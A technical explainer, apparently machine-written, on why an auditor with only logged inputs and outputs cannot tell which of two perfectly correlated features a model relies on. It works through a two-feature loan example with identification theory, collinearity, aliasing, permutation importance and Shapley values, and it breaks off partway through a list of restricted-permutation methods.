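# Identifying which feature a model relies on when audit data contain perfectly correlated features

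## Reliance, audit logs and features that always occur together

A machine-learning model takes a set of input variables, called features, and returns an output such as a score, a label or a decision. The model's *reliance* on a feature is how much the output changes when that feature changes and the others stay the same. Two models can make the same decisions on the same cases and yet rely on different features, so an auditor may want to know about reliance as well as results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system against predetermined criteria. An audit may examine what the system has already done or test it on situations that have not yet come up. An auditor who can only examine past behavior will have trouble telling which of two features a model relies on if the two always occurred together.

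One reason to ask which feature a model relies on is discrimination by proxy. A lender that leaves race out of its model may still include a feature that tracks race closely enough to stand in for it. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes such a case. The lender, Earnest Operations, used the average default rate associated with an applicant's college in its underwriting model. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalized, and the company agreed to drop the variable. The office already knew what the variable was and objected to its effect on outcomes. But under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), unequal effects alone no longer count as discrimination in US federal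 credit law. A neutral criterion breaks the law only if it functions as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor people by that trait. No test of a model can establish intention, but anyone bringing such a case would presumably also have to show which criterion the decisions depended on.

The other, practical reason is that a model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data but stops doing so after deployment. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) deliberately created one in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit, and the networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same sort. When the researchers then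 edited individual digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, exactly as often as hue-based labels do. The shortcut was a laboratory construction, but those networks would have passed an ordinary accuracy check.

### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank's loan model has only two inputs. Feature A is 1 if the applicant lives in district 7 and 0 otherwise. Feature B is 1 if the application came through branch 7 and 0 otherwise. The auditor has a log of 10,000 past applications, with A, B and the model's decision for each. A and B are both 1 in half of the applications and both 0 in the other half. The model refused exactly those applications in which both were 1.

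| | B = 0 (another branch) | B = 1 (branch 7) |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0 (lives elsewhere)** | 5,000 cases, all approved | no cases |
| **A = 1 (lives in district 7)** | no cases | 5,000 cases, all refused |

The two filled cells hold the *matched* inputs, where the features agree, as they do in the log. The two empty cells would hold the *mismatched* inputs, which are a resident of district 7 who applied at another branch and someone from outside the district who applied at branch 7.

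We can't tell from the log whether the refusals depend on where people live (A) or on the branch where they applied (B), because four different decision rules would have produced this same table for the 10,000 people in it. The difference will matter if the bank closes branch 7 and its customers start applying across town, because a model that uses only A will keep refusing them and a model that uses only B will approve them.

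### Three meanings of reliance

Writers on the subject use "reliance" and its near-synonyms for at least three things, and a model can have one of them without another.

Reliance, unless qualified, means the change in the model's output when one feature changes and the other stays fixed. The output f(a, b) is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, so the model's reliance on A, with B fixed at b, is f(1, b) − f(0, b). This compares an applicant from district 7 with one from elsewhere, both of whom applied at another branch if b = 0 and at branch 7 if b = 1. The two differences need not be equal. If a model refuses only when A and B are both 1, its output depends on A at branch 7 but not at other branches. A single number may therefore not describe how much a model relies on A.

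*Model reliance*, by contrast, concerns accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed the measure with COMPAS in mind, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The worry was that COMPAS might depend on race, sex or proxies for them. Let X₁ be the feature of interest, X₂ all the other features, Y the true outcome, and L a loss function that scores errors, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Draw two cases, i and j, independently from the population. Keep the outcome and the other features of case j, but give it the X₁ of case i. The expected loss on such spliced cases, divided by the expected loss on ordinary ones, is the model reliance:

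$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\{f,(Y^{(j)},X_1^{(i)},X_2^{(j)})\}}{\mathbb{E}\,L\{f,(Y,X_1,X_2)\}}$$

The splice leaves X₁ with the same spread of values as before and cuts its ties both to the outcome and to the other features. If a model errs on 5% of ordinary cases and 10% of spliced ones, its model reliance is 2. A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature costs nothing. Values below 1 can occur, for example when a model treats a feature as a sign of higher risk and it is really a sign of lower risk. Fisher and colleagues also allow a version that subtracts the two losses instead of dividing them, and an auditor will sometimes need it. Suppose the auditor has no repayment data and takes the model's own logged decisions as the outcome Y. The ordinary loss is then zero, and the ratio has no value. (There is a conditional version too, which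 measures only what X₁ adds to the other features.)

Reliance and model reliance can easily differ. Suppose a bank's model refuses every application that arrives on an odd-numbered day, and the day has nothing to do with repayment. Changing the day flips the decision, so reliance on the day is as high as it can be. Shuffling the day across applicants leaves the error rate unchanged, so model reliance is 1, the value for no reliance. An applicant with a grievance will care about the flipped decision, while a statistician deciding which variables to measure carefully may reasonably look at accuracy.

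The last meaning of reliance is *internal use*, where the feature plays some part in the model's computation. If changing A alone changes the output, some part of the computation must carry information about A. But a model can use A internally even if changing A doesn't change the output, because a network might pick up A along two paths whose effects cancel, or compute something from A that every later step ignores. Internal use still matters to auditors. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

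All three are properties of one given model, and none of them measures how much a feature matters in the world. Fisher and colleagues chose the word "reliance" over "importance" partly to make this distinction. Suppose the main employer in district 7 shuts down and residents begin to default, while the choice of branch does not affect repayment. Residence is then important, but a model that uses only the branch has zero reliance on residence. Another common procedure is to train one model with a feature and another without it, then compare their losses. Fisher and colleagues call the result *algorithm reliance*, because the two models have the fitting algorithm in common, and point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature.

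### What the auditor can get at

Which of these an auditor can hope to measure depends on access, and four levels of it matter here.

| Access | What the auditor can do | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Read a fixed record of inputs and outputs, without adding to it | Read the 10,000 decisions |
| Query access | Submit new inputs and see the outputs | Submit an applicant from district 7 who applied at branch 3 |
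| Ability to retrain | Run the training procedure again, on the same data or on altered data | Train a new model without the district column |
| Access to weights | Inspect and alter the model's parameters and intermediate values | Trace what the model does with the district input |

Published schemes classify access somewhat differently. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access (the auditor designs inputs and sees outputs), grey-box access (the auditor also has some internal information), white-box access (the auditor sees everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data. Black-box access in this sense includes queries, so an auditor with only a log has less than black-box access. This position is not rare, according to Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026). In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, which covers investigations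 after something has gone wrong, they judge that the most common investigator is a firm that deployed someone else's model and has its logs and prompts but neither weights nor training data. They also note that providers sometimes update a model without notice, so an auditor who later gains query access may not be querying the model that produced the log.

The law can also lead an auditor to use the log. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur describe the implementing rules, under which the auditor must use historical data from actual use of a tool, unless there are too few data for a statistically significant result, in which case the auditor may use test data created for the audit. The required figures include selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, which an auditor can calculate from a log. The log in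 the loan case also fully records the outcomes, with the model refusing every applicant from district 7 and nobody else, but it doesn't show which feature the model relied on.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least query access. They reason that the same training data or procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so only access to the trained model itself gives firm evidence about how it behaves. An auditor who retrains therefore learns what the procedure tends to produce, whereas fine-tuning continues the training of the existing model. Access to weights is the scarcest of the four, at least for the largest systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box queries, and *Frontier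 AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as currently highly limited.

### Support and identification

In statistics, the *support* of the data is the set of feature combinations that occur with positive probability. If the empty cells in the loan log's table reflect how applications really arise, the support contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). We can learn about a function from data only on the support. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in econometrics, gives the example of an experimenter who chooses a temperature and records an outcome. The experimenter learns nothing about temperatures that the apparatus cannot reach, however many runs there are.

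The data *identify* a quantity if the whole population they come from, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. The definition refers to the population because identification comes before estimation. Lewbel stresses that without identification, no estimator can converge on the true value as the sample grows. Values that fit the same population equally well are *observationally equivalent* and make up the *identified set*. Take the model's reliance on A among people who applied at other branches, f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). The log fixes f(0, 0) at 0, an approval, but contains no information about f(1, 0), so the difference could be 0 or 1. The log excludes −1, but the identified set still contains both "no reliance" and "complete reliance", and another million applications of the same kind would not shrink it.

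Lewbel lists perfect collinearity as a common reason that identification fails. In a regression Y = a + bX + cZ + e, we cannot separate b from c if X is a linear function of Z. More flexible methods usually have the same problem when X is any fixed function of Z. Here, two features are *perfectly correlated* when each can be computed exactly from the other on every input that occurs. They need not be equal; B could be the opposite of A. If the computation works in only one direction, the auditor can learn slightly more. For example, if each postcode belongs to one district but a district contains many postcodes, the data can show what happens when the postcode varies within a district, but not what happens when the district varies and the postcode stays the same.

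Scrambling the log does not solve this problem. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, applied the measure of Fisher and colleagues to human decision-makers such as Supreme Court justices, whom a researcher can observe but not query. He had to assume that every combination the scrambling creates also occurs in the data. In his example of a failure, two binary features are never equal, so scrambling produces the pair (0, 0), for which there are no observed decisions to average. In the loan log, the two features are always equal, so the missing pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone with query access could submit (1, 0) to the model and get an output, but that output may be *extrapolation*, an output on an input unlike any in the model's training.

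All of this applies only to perfect correlation. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 applicants had lived in district 7 and applied elsewhere. The correlation between A and B would still be about 0.996, and a regression would have inflated standard errors, but the auditor could look up what the model did with those 20 people. If the model had two inputs and no randomness, one of these cases would be enough to determine f(1, 0). With more inputs or a noisy output, 20 cases might give only an imprecise answer, but a longer log would improve it. When the correlation is perfect, the data can't give an answer because they contain no such cases.

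Khanzadeh and colleagues distinguish combinations that the data-collecting process can produce but has not yet produced from combinations that it produces with probability zero. Only the first kind will appear as data accumulate, but both are empty cells in a finite log, so the auditor may not know which kind a missing combination is. If mismatched applications arrived independently at a rate of 3 in 10,000, a log of 10,000 applications would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The loan log is good evidence that mismatches are rare, but it does not prove that they are impossible. They would be impossible if, for example, the bank's software routed every application to the branch of the applicant's home district, and the auditor would have to learn that from the bank.

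## Why identical predictions cannot show which feature is used

Suppose the bank confirms that its software sent every application to the branch in the applicant's home district, so A and B could not differ while the bank kept the log. A model that uses only A and a model that uses only B would then have produced the same log. Because the proof assumes very little, most of the evidence an auditor might add to the log would not help.

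### The proof

Let g be a rule that turns a single feature into a decision. In the loan case, g(1) = 1, a refusal, and g(0) = 0, an approval. The *A-reader* is the model f_A(a, b) = g(a), which uses only residence, and the *B-reader* is the model f_B(a, b) = g(b), which uses only the branch.

Take any applicant who can appear in the log. For this applicant A = B, so g(A) = g(B), and the two models return the same decision. Because this is true of every applicant who can appear, the features and the decision have the same joint distribution under both models:

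$$P\{A=a,\;B=b,\;f_A(A,B)=y\}=P\{A=a,\;B=b,\;f_B(A,B)=y\}\quad\text{for all }a,b,y$$

A log of n applications is a list of n such triples. If the same people apply, the two models produce the same list, so any particular list is equally probable under both. Any statistic the auditor computes from the list, such as a correlation, a p-value or an importance score, therefore has the same distribution whichever model the bank runs. A procedure that correctly returns "residence" when the bank runs the A-reader will wrongly return it just as often when the bank runs the B-reader.

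The argument does not require yes-or-no features or applicants who are independent of one another. If the models also use income, we replace g(a) with g(a, income) and the argument still holds. If B is a relabeling of A rather than a copy, the B-reader first converts B back into A. If the models decide partly at random, individual log entries may differ by chance, but the distributions are still the same.

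The proof assumes that both models are possible. If the bank's documentation establishes that the district column never reaches the model, the auditor can rule out the A-reader, but on the basis of the documentation, not the log. The proof also assumes that the log holds only inputs and outputs. A log that also listed the database fields the software fetched for each decision might well differ between the two models.

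Starting with a probability for each model doesn't help an auditor tell them apart. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the data, and here that ratio is 1. An auditor who thought the B-reader was three times as likely as the A-reader before reading the log should still think so afterward.

### Four models and a fixed sum

The loan table has two empty cells. One is u = f(1, 0), the decision on a resident of district 7 who applied at another branch, and the other is v = f(0, 1), the decision on a nonresident who applied at branch 7. With yes-or-no outputs, there are four ways to fill them.

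| Model | u = f(1, 0) | v = f(0, 1) | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-reader | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B-reader | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND (refuses if A and B are both 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR (refuses if A or B is 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two columns boil reliance down to one number per feature, namely the average absolute change in the output when we pick an applicant at random and replace one feature with a fresh, independent draw. (This is also the subtracted version of Fisher and colleagues' model reliance, if we take the model's own decisions as the outcome and absolute error as the loss.)

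To compute it for A, note that half of the applicants are at (0, 0). For them the fresh value of A is 1 half of the time, which moves them to (1, 0) and changes the output from 0 to u. The other half are at (1, 1). For them the fresh value is 0 half of the time, which moves them to (0, 1) and changes the output from 1 to v. The same steps with the features exchanged give the figure for B:

$$R_A=\tfrac14u+\tfrac14(1-v)=\frac{1-v+u}{4},\qquad R_B=\frac{1-u+v}{4}$$

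Each of these can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, but u and v cancel when we add them, so the sum is 0.5 for every model that fits the log. For instance, a model that refuses applicants at (1, 0) with probability 0.7 and at (0, 1) with probability 0.3 has reliances of 0.35 and 0.15. The identified set for the pair is the whole line segment from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). The auditor can therefore learn how much the model relies on the two features together, but nothing about how that reliance is split between them.

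We can also get the joint figure from the log by redrawing A and B as a pair. A redrawn pair is always (0, 0) or (1, 1), so we never need the model's output for an empty cell, and the decision flips half the time. This figure equals the sum of the separate reliances because the logged outputs are 0 and 1, the most extreme values available. Suppose the model had instead scored applicants at (0, 0) as 0.2 and those at (1, 1) as 0.6. The joint reliance would be 0.2, but the separate reliances could add up to anything from 0.2 to 0.6, because the model might give mismatched applicants a score outside the range in the log.

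AND relies on each feature as much as OR does, but the two models make opposite decisions about every mismatched applicant. If branch 7 closes and its customers apply across town, AND approves all of them, while OR refuses all those who live in district 7. So even an auditor who learned how reliance is split between the features would not always know what the model will do.

### More evidence of the same kind

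Adding more matched applications to the log does not fill the empty cells. Khanzadeh and colleagues count the models that remain possible in a class of systems with yes-or-no variables. When there is no noise and the auditor knows which variables feed into which, each combination of inputs missing from the data can have either output, so m missing combinations leave 2^m models that fit perfectly. In the loan case m is 2, which gives the four models above. In their colored-digit experiment, they gave an auditor 3,000 images in which hue tracked size. Each candidate description of a network consisted of 72 numbers, and the log left 69 of them unconstrained or only bounded.

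Held-out accuracy, the usual check on a trained model, cannot show which feature the model uses either. Applications that the bank sets aside for testing come from the same source as the rest, so they are matched too, and all four loan models score the same on them. The most accurate models can even be ones that use the unintended feature. In the digit experiment, all the networks whose structure fitted the auditor's candidate descriptions scored at least 98.6% on held-out images. Those that had learned to read hue scored highest, at 100%, presumably because hue is easier to read than handwriting. Yet the intended description, in which a network goes by shape, gave an output probability for the hue readers that was off by more than 0.05 on 32% of the edits that the researchers allowed.

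True outcomes do not distinguish the models either. Suppose the bank learned whether every applicant, including those it refused, would have repaid. The A-reader and the B-reader would have made the same mistakes about the same people, so comparing their decisions with the outcomes would give the same result for both. It also would not help to know from another study that residence affects repayment and the branch does not. That is a fact about borrowers, and a model that uses only the branch predicts their behavior equally well as long as the two features match.

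An auditor might also build a reference model that uses only residence and find that it agrees with the bank's model on all 10,000 applications in the log. A reference model that uses only the branch would agree just as often, so the agreement does not show which feature the bank's model uses. Lei You (2026) proves a general result about such comparisons in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*. He defines a model's uniqueness as the average size, over a reference distribution of inputs, of the part of its output that no fixed weighted mixture of other models can reproduce. He then constructs two collections of models. In the first, every model always returns 0. The second differs only in that the target model returns 1 on inputs that never reach the logs. The two collections produce identical logs, but the target's uniqueness is zero in the first and positive in the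 second, so no procedure can recover uniqueness from logs of any length.

In the loan case, we can use a reference distribution in which A and B vary independently, with the A-reader as the only comparison model. The bank's model then has a uniqueness of 0 if it is the A-reader and 0.5 if it is the B-reader, because the two disagree on the mismatched half of the inputs. This result assumes that each model's output is fixed by its input, that the logs of all the models are confined to the same part of the input space, and that the reference distribution gives some weight to inputs outside that part. The last assumption matters most here. An auditor who cared only about applicants like those in the log would give the mismatched inputs no weight, so the A-reader and the B-reader would be interchangeable for that auditor.

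### Duplicate columns and aliased effects

The collinear regression mentioned earlier is an old version of this problem. Substituting A for B in Y = β₀ + β_A A + β_B B + e gives Y = β₀ + (β_A + β_B)A + e, so the data determine the sum of the two coefficients but not their individual values. On the loan log the intercept is 0 and the sum is 1, so the (β_A, β_B) pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all fit perfectly.

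Statisticians call the combinations of coefficients that the data can determine *estimable functions*. According to *Estimable Functions*, part of the manual for the statistics package SAS, a combination is estimable if and only if its weights are themselves a combination of the rows of the data table. With a leading 1 for the intercept, the loan table has only two distinct rows, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 1, 1), the weights for β_A + β_B, so the sum is estimable. The difference β_A − β_B has weights (0, 1, −1), and it is not estimable because every combination of the two rows has equal second and third entries. The auditor therefore cannot even test whether the two coefficients are equal.

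Software often still reports separate coefficients for the features. *Collinearity and Multicollinearity* gives an example in which the statistics package R fits a regression on three occupational categories with one redundant column. R estimates two of the category coefficients and prints "NA" for the third. Dropping B from the loan log in this way would give A a coefficient of 1 and make the bank's model look as if it used only A. Giles (2014), an econometrician, instead solves a similar regression with the Moore–Penrose inverse, which picks the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. On the loan log, this would give each feature a coefficient of 0.5. He warns that such numbers are not estimates of the individual coefficients, and that only the estimable combinations are meaningful. In his view, collinearity is best understood as a shortage of information. More data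 or restrictions on the coefficients can sometimes make up for it, but not always.

Linear regression is itself quite a strong restriction. It requires the effects of A and B to be additive, with u + v = 1, which rules out both AND and OR. But it still allows the A-reader, the B-reader and everything between them. Economists who study treatment effects without assuming linearity require *overlap*, which Lewbel describes as having both treated and untreated people in the data at every value of the other variables. If living in district 7 is the treatment and the branch is the other variable, overlap fails at every branch, because everyone at branch 7 lives in the district and nobody at the other branches does.

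In designed experiments, people create the same problem on purpose to save money. An experiment on three factors with two settings each has eight possible combinations. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes a design that runs only four of them. The experimenter codes each setting as −1 or +1 and always sets factor 3 to the product of factors 1 and 2. The calculation meant to give the effect of factor 3, c₃, then gives c₃ + c₁₂, where c₁₂ is the interaction of factors 1 and 2. The two effects are *aliased*, and repeating the same four runs any number of times will not separate them.

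The loan log amounts to half of a two-factor experiment in which the setting of B always equals that of A. If a and b are A and B recoded as −1 and +1, we can write any of the models as

$$f=c_0+c_A a+c_B b+c_{AB}\,ab$$

Solving for c_A from the four cells gives (1 − v + u)/4, which is the reliance on A calculated above, and c_B is likewise the reliance on B. On matched inputs a = b and ab = 1, so the equation reduces to f = (c₀ + c_AB) + (c_A + c_B)a. The log therefore fixes both sums at 0.5. The sum c_A + c_B is the sum of the reliances, and c₀ + c_AB is the average refusal rate over all four cells plus the interaction. AND and OR differ in the two terms of c₀ + c_AB. The average is 0.25 and the interaction 0.25 for AND, while for OR they are 0.75 and −0.25.

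Experimenters handle aliasing by assuming that interactions are small compared with the effects of single factors, so that c₃ + c₁₂ is close to c₃. NIST calls this the sparsity of effects assumption. It is often reasonable, but it does not help the auditor, because the aliased quantities in the loan case are the effects of two single factors. Assuming that one of them is negligible would presuppose which feature the model uses.

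### Underspecification

Machine-learning researchers encountered the problem when models passed their tests and then failed in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found underspecification common in modern pipelines, including those based on deep learning, and found that people often treated the resulting models as equivalent. They considered underspecification a key reason why models often behave unexpectedly badly in real use.

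Underspecification describes a pipeline, whereas the auditor wants to know about one finished model. It is also a milder problem, because two equally accurate models may make mistakes on different people, and the auditor can then see from a log that they differ. When features are perfectly correlated, two models can agree on every case, so the auditor cannot tell them apart from the log.

### How often the auditor must be wrong

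It is possible to put numbers on the damage. Khanzadeh and colleagues call theirs the *observational floor*. Let V₀ be the set of models that fit the log, and let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which models P and P′ give different answers. The auditor studies the log and reports a model P̂. Then, whatever method the auditor uses,

$$\sup_{P^*\in V_0}\mathbb{E}\,R(\hat P,P^*)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{P,P'\in V_0}R(P,P')$$

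The left side is the auditor's worst-case expected error, where P* is the true model. The proof starts from two models that both fit the log. The auditor sees the same data under either model, so the probability of any given report is the same under both. If the models disagree on a share δ of the interventions, any report must differ from at least one of them on each of those interventions, so its errors against the two models add up to at least δ. The auditor's expected error against at least one of the models is therefore at least δ/2.

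If the permitted interventions lead only to the two mismatched cells, with equal weight, then the A-reader and the B-reader disagree on every intervention, so δ is 1 and the floor is one half. An auditor who fills in these empty cells by tossing a coin achieves exactly this floor. Any definite answer does worse in the worst case, because each of the four models has another that differs from it in both cells.

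The theorem assumes yes-or-no variables, no causal loops, and a known list of which variables can affect which. The floor stays above zero as the log grows only if some permitted intervention distinguishes two ways of filling the cells that can never occur. A version for continuous variables covers the digit networks. There, an auditor with only the log must be off by at least 0.16 in expected output probability for some network that fits it, however many images the log contains. (The researchers get below the floor by querying the network on edited images, with a procedure for choosing the edits.)

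An auditor can also decline to answer. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, work out what that buys, in the setting of software agents that propose updates to themselves or to the systems they run. In one of their illustrations, a hospital considers a rule that gives on-call doctors temporary permission to export data. The test record is spotless, but whether the permissions really expire depends on a configuration that the record does not contain. The verifier can approve the update, hold it back or abstain. Suppose a safe world and a harmful world produce records with the same distribution. Then the probabilities of approving (p), holding (q) and abstaining (r) are the same in both. Approval is the error in the harmful world and holding is the error in the safe one, and since p + q = 1 − r,

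$$\max(p,q)\ge\frac{1-r}{2}$$

For the loan auditor, the two worlds are the A-reader and the B-reader, and the two answers are "residence" and "branch". An auditor who abstains 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of these worlds. Abstaining more often lowers this bound, but it reaches zero only if the auditor always abstains. Auditors cannot abstain only in the cases they would get wrong, because those cases look the same as the others.

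Behera and Payal describe this as a standard argument applied to a new setting. It assumes that the records have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, that the worlds require opposite decisions, and that any randomness the verifier uses is independent of the record and works the same way in both. They also built 272 pairs of simulated worlds with 50 rounds each and ran nine decision rules on them. All 13,600 pairs of records matched byte for byte, and each rule made the same decisions in both worlds of every pair. They built the pairs to match, so this test checks whether hidden information leaked into the records, not how often such pairs arise in practice.

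Both bounds concern the worst case, and an auditor with good outside information may do much better on average. If nine in ten banks with this kind of software run B-readers, an auditor who always answers "branch" will be right for nine banks in ten, even without opening the log.

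## What importance scores report when two features always agree

Software for explaining models usually gives every feature its own importance score, including residence and branch, even though these two never differ in the log. By the proof above, a score computed only from matched inputs is the same for all four loan models, so an auditor needs a score that also uses mismatched inputs to tell the models apart.

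### Shuffling a feature or leaving it out

*Permutation importance* is one of the oldest scores still in common use. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column, runs the model on the altered rows and records how much its loss rises. This increase estimates the subtracted version of model reliance. Breiman used a single random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues average over all possible swaps between cases.

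An auditor who can query the bank's model can treat its logged decisions as the correct outcomes and count each changed decision as one error. The importance scores then equal the reliances worked out earlier, such as 0.5 for residence and 0 for the branch under the A-reader. All of these scores depend on model outputs that are missing from the log.

An auditor with only the log might train a stand-in model on it and shuffle that model's inputs instead. But the stand-in's predictions for the empty cells depend on how it learns, and they may differ from the bank's model. A decision tree, for example, may split on whichever of two identical columns comes first. If that column is residence, residence will score 0.5 and the branch 0, whatever the bank's model does.

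To score residence, *conditional model reliance*, also from Fisher and colleagues, swaps residence values only among people who applied at the same branch. These swaps change nothing in the loan log, so both features score zero (in the subtracted form) under all four models. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an analyst who wants to know what a model gets from accumulated wealth alone when age and wealth both predict promotion. For residence in the loan log, the answer to that question is zero, because residence contains no information that the branch does not. But a zero score doesn't show that a model ignores residence, since the A-reader scores zero and uses only residence.

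Dropping either the residence or the branch column and retraining also gives a score of zero, because the new model learns the same decisions from the remaining column. An analyst who discarded every feature with a score of zero would discard both. A model retrained without either column could only make the same guess for everyone, and it would be wrong half the time. Removing the two columns together therefore raises the loss by 0.5, which shows that the pair matters.

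### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players join the game one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders of joining. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe how this carries over to models. The players are the features of one particular input, and the payoff w(S) is the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set S. With two features there are two orders, so

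$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[w(A)-w(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[w(A,B)-w(B)\big]$$

and φ_B is the same with A and B exchanged.

Suppose an applicant at (1, 1) was refused. If we know neither feature, the expected output is the overall refusal rate, so w(∅) = 0.5. If we know both, it is f(1, 1), so w(A, B) = 1. The two credits must therefore add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. How they divide depends on w(A) and w(B), which two schools calculate differently because they treat the unknown feature differently.

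*Conditional* Shapley values (Chen and colleagues call them observational) average over the people who share the known feature. Everyone in the log who lives in district 7 was refused, as was everyone who applied at branch 7, so w(A) = w(B) = 1. Then φ_A = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and φ_B is also 0.25. The calculation uses only logged decisions, so both values are the same for all four models.

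*Interventional* Shapley values, also called marginal, hold the known feature fixed and draw the other one from the whole population, as if the two had nothing to do with each other. Writing u for f(1, 0) and v for f(0, 1) as before, we get w(A) = (1 + u)/2 and w(B) = (1 + v)/2, and so

$$\phi_A=\frac{1+u-v}{4},\qquad \phi_B=\frac{1-u+v}{4}$$

These values happen to equal the permutation scores. At (0, 0) they have the same size and the opposite sign, so averaging their absolute values over all applicants gives the same numbers.

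| Score (residence, branch) | Inputs it needs | A-reader | B-reader | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | matched and mismatched | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Conditional reliance (subtracted) | matched | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Drop and retrain | matched | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley at (1, 1) | matched | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
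| Interventional Shapley at (1, 1) | matched and mismatched | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

No score in the table distinguishes AND from OR. But computing the interventional values requires the outputs u and v, which are enough to tell all four models apart. When only two features are in question, the auditor would do better to report u and v instead of the scores.

### Permutation and extrapolation

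Many statisticians distrust permutation importance because it creates mismatched inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, argue that it forces models to extrapolate. For example, if the features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent, except that features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9 in some runs. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases at a time, then ranked the features by permutation importance.

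When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still ranked everything correctly, but the forests and networks put features 1 and 2 above the three other features of equal weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. In a variant where the correlated pair had a weight of 0.8, larger samples corrected the ranks under weak correlation, but under strong correlation the pair still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

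A smaller simulation shows where the distortion comes from. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. Where there were data, the forests' predictions correctly varied with feature 1. Hardly any cases had one feature high and the other low, so for those combinations each tree used the average outcome from cases where both features were high or both were low, depending on where its splits fell. In those regions the predictions also varied with feature 2, and shuffling moved many cases there. Neural networks had a different problem. When 100 of them were trained on data of this kind, their predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near them.

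Linear regression did well because it extrapolates linearly and the true relationship was linear. At a correlation of 1, this would not help, because the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients.

Hooker and Mentch judged the scores in these simulations against the equation that generated the data, so a high score for an irrelevant feature counted as an error. But the forests did respond to feature 2 in the empty regions, and the score described those forests accurately. An auditor who wants to know about one given model can therefore accept much of what Hooker and Mentch found and still use permutation importance. The remaining objection is that the score gives a lot of weight to inputs that may never occur, and whether impossible inputs are a fair test is a separate question.

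Hooker and Mentch recommend either shuffling a feature only in ways consistent with the other features or training a new model after dropping or shuffling it. In their simulations, these alternatives ranked the features the same way. They all gave the correlated features less importance than their weights would suggest, since each feature could partly substitute for the other. In a real data set of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they retrained after shuffling it, presumably because other weather and calendar columns carried much of the same information. For correlated features, the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle the pair together and then retrain.

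### Restricted permutations as the correlation reaches 1

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, who include Rudin from the team behind model reliance, developed three ways of keeping the altered rows close to the data:

- *Gaussian conditional reliance* rescales every feature to a bell curve, predicts the feature of interest from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back and undoes the rescaling.
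- *Gaussian knockoffs* also start by rescaling, but then replace the feature with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features.
- Their *ALE indices* (for accumulated local effects) divide a feature's range into short intervals and move each case only between the ends of the interval it is already in.

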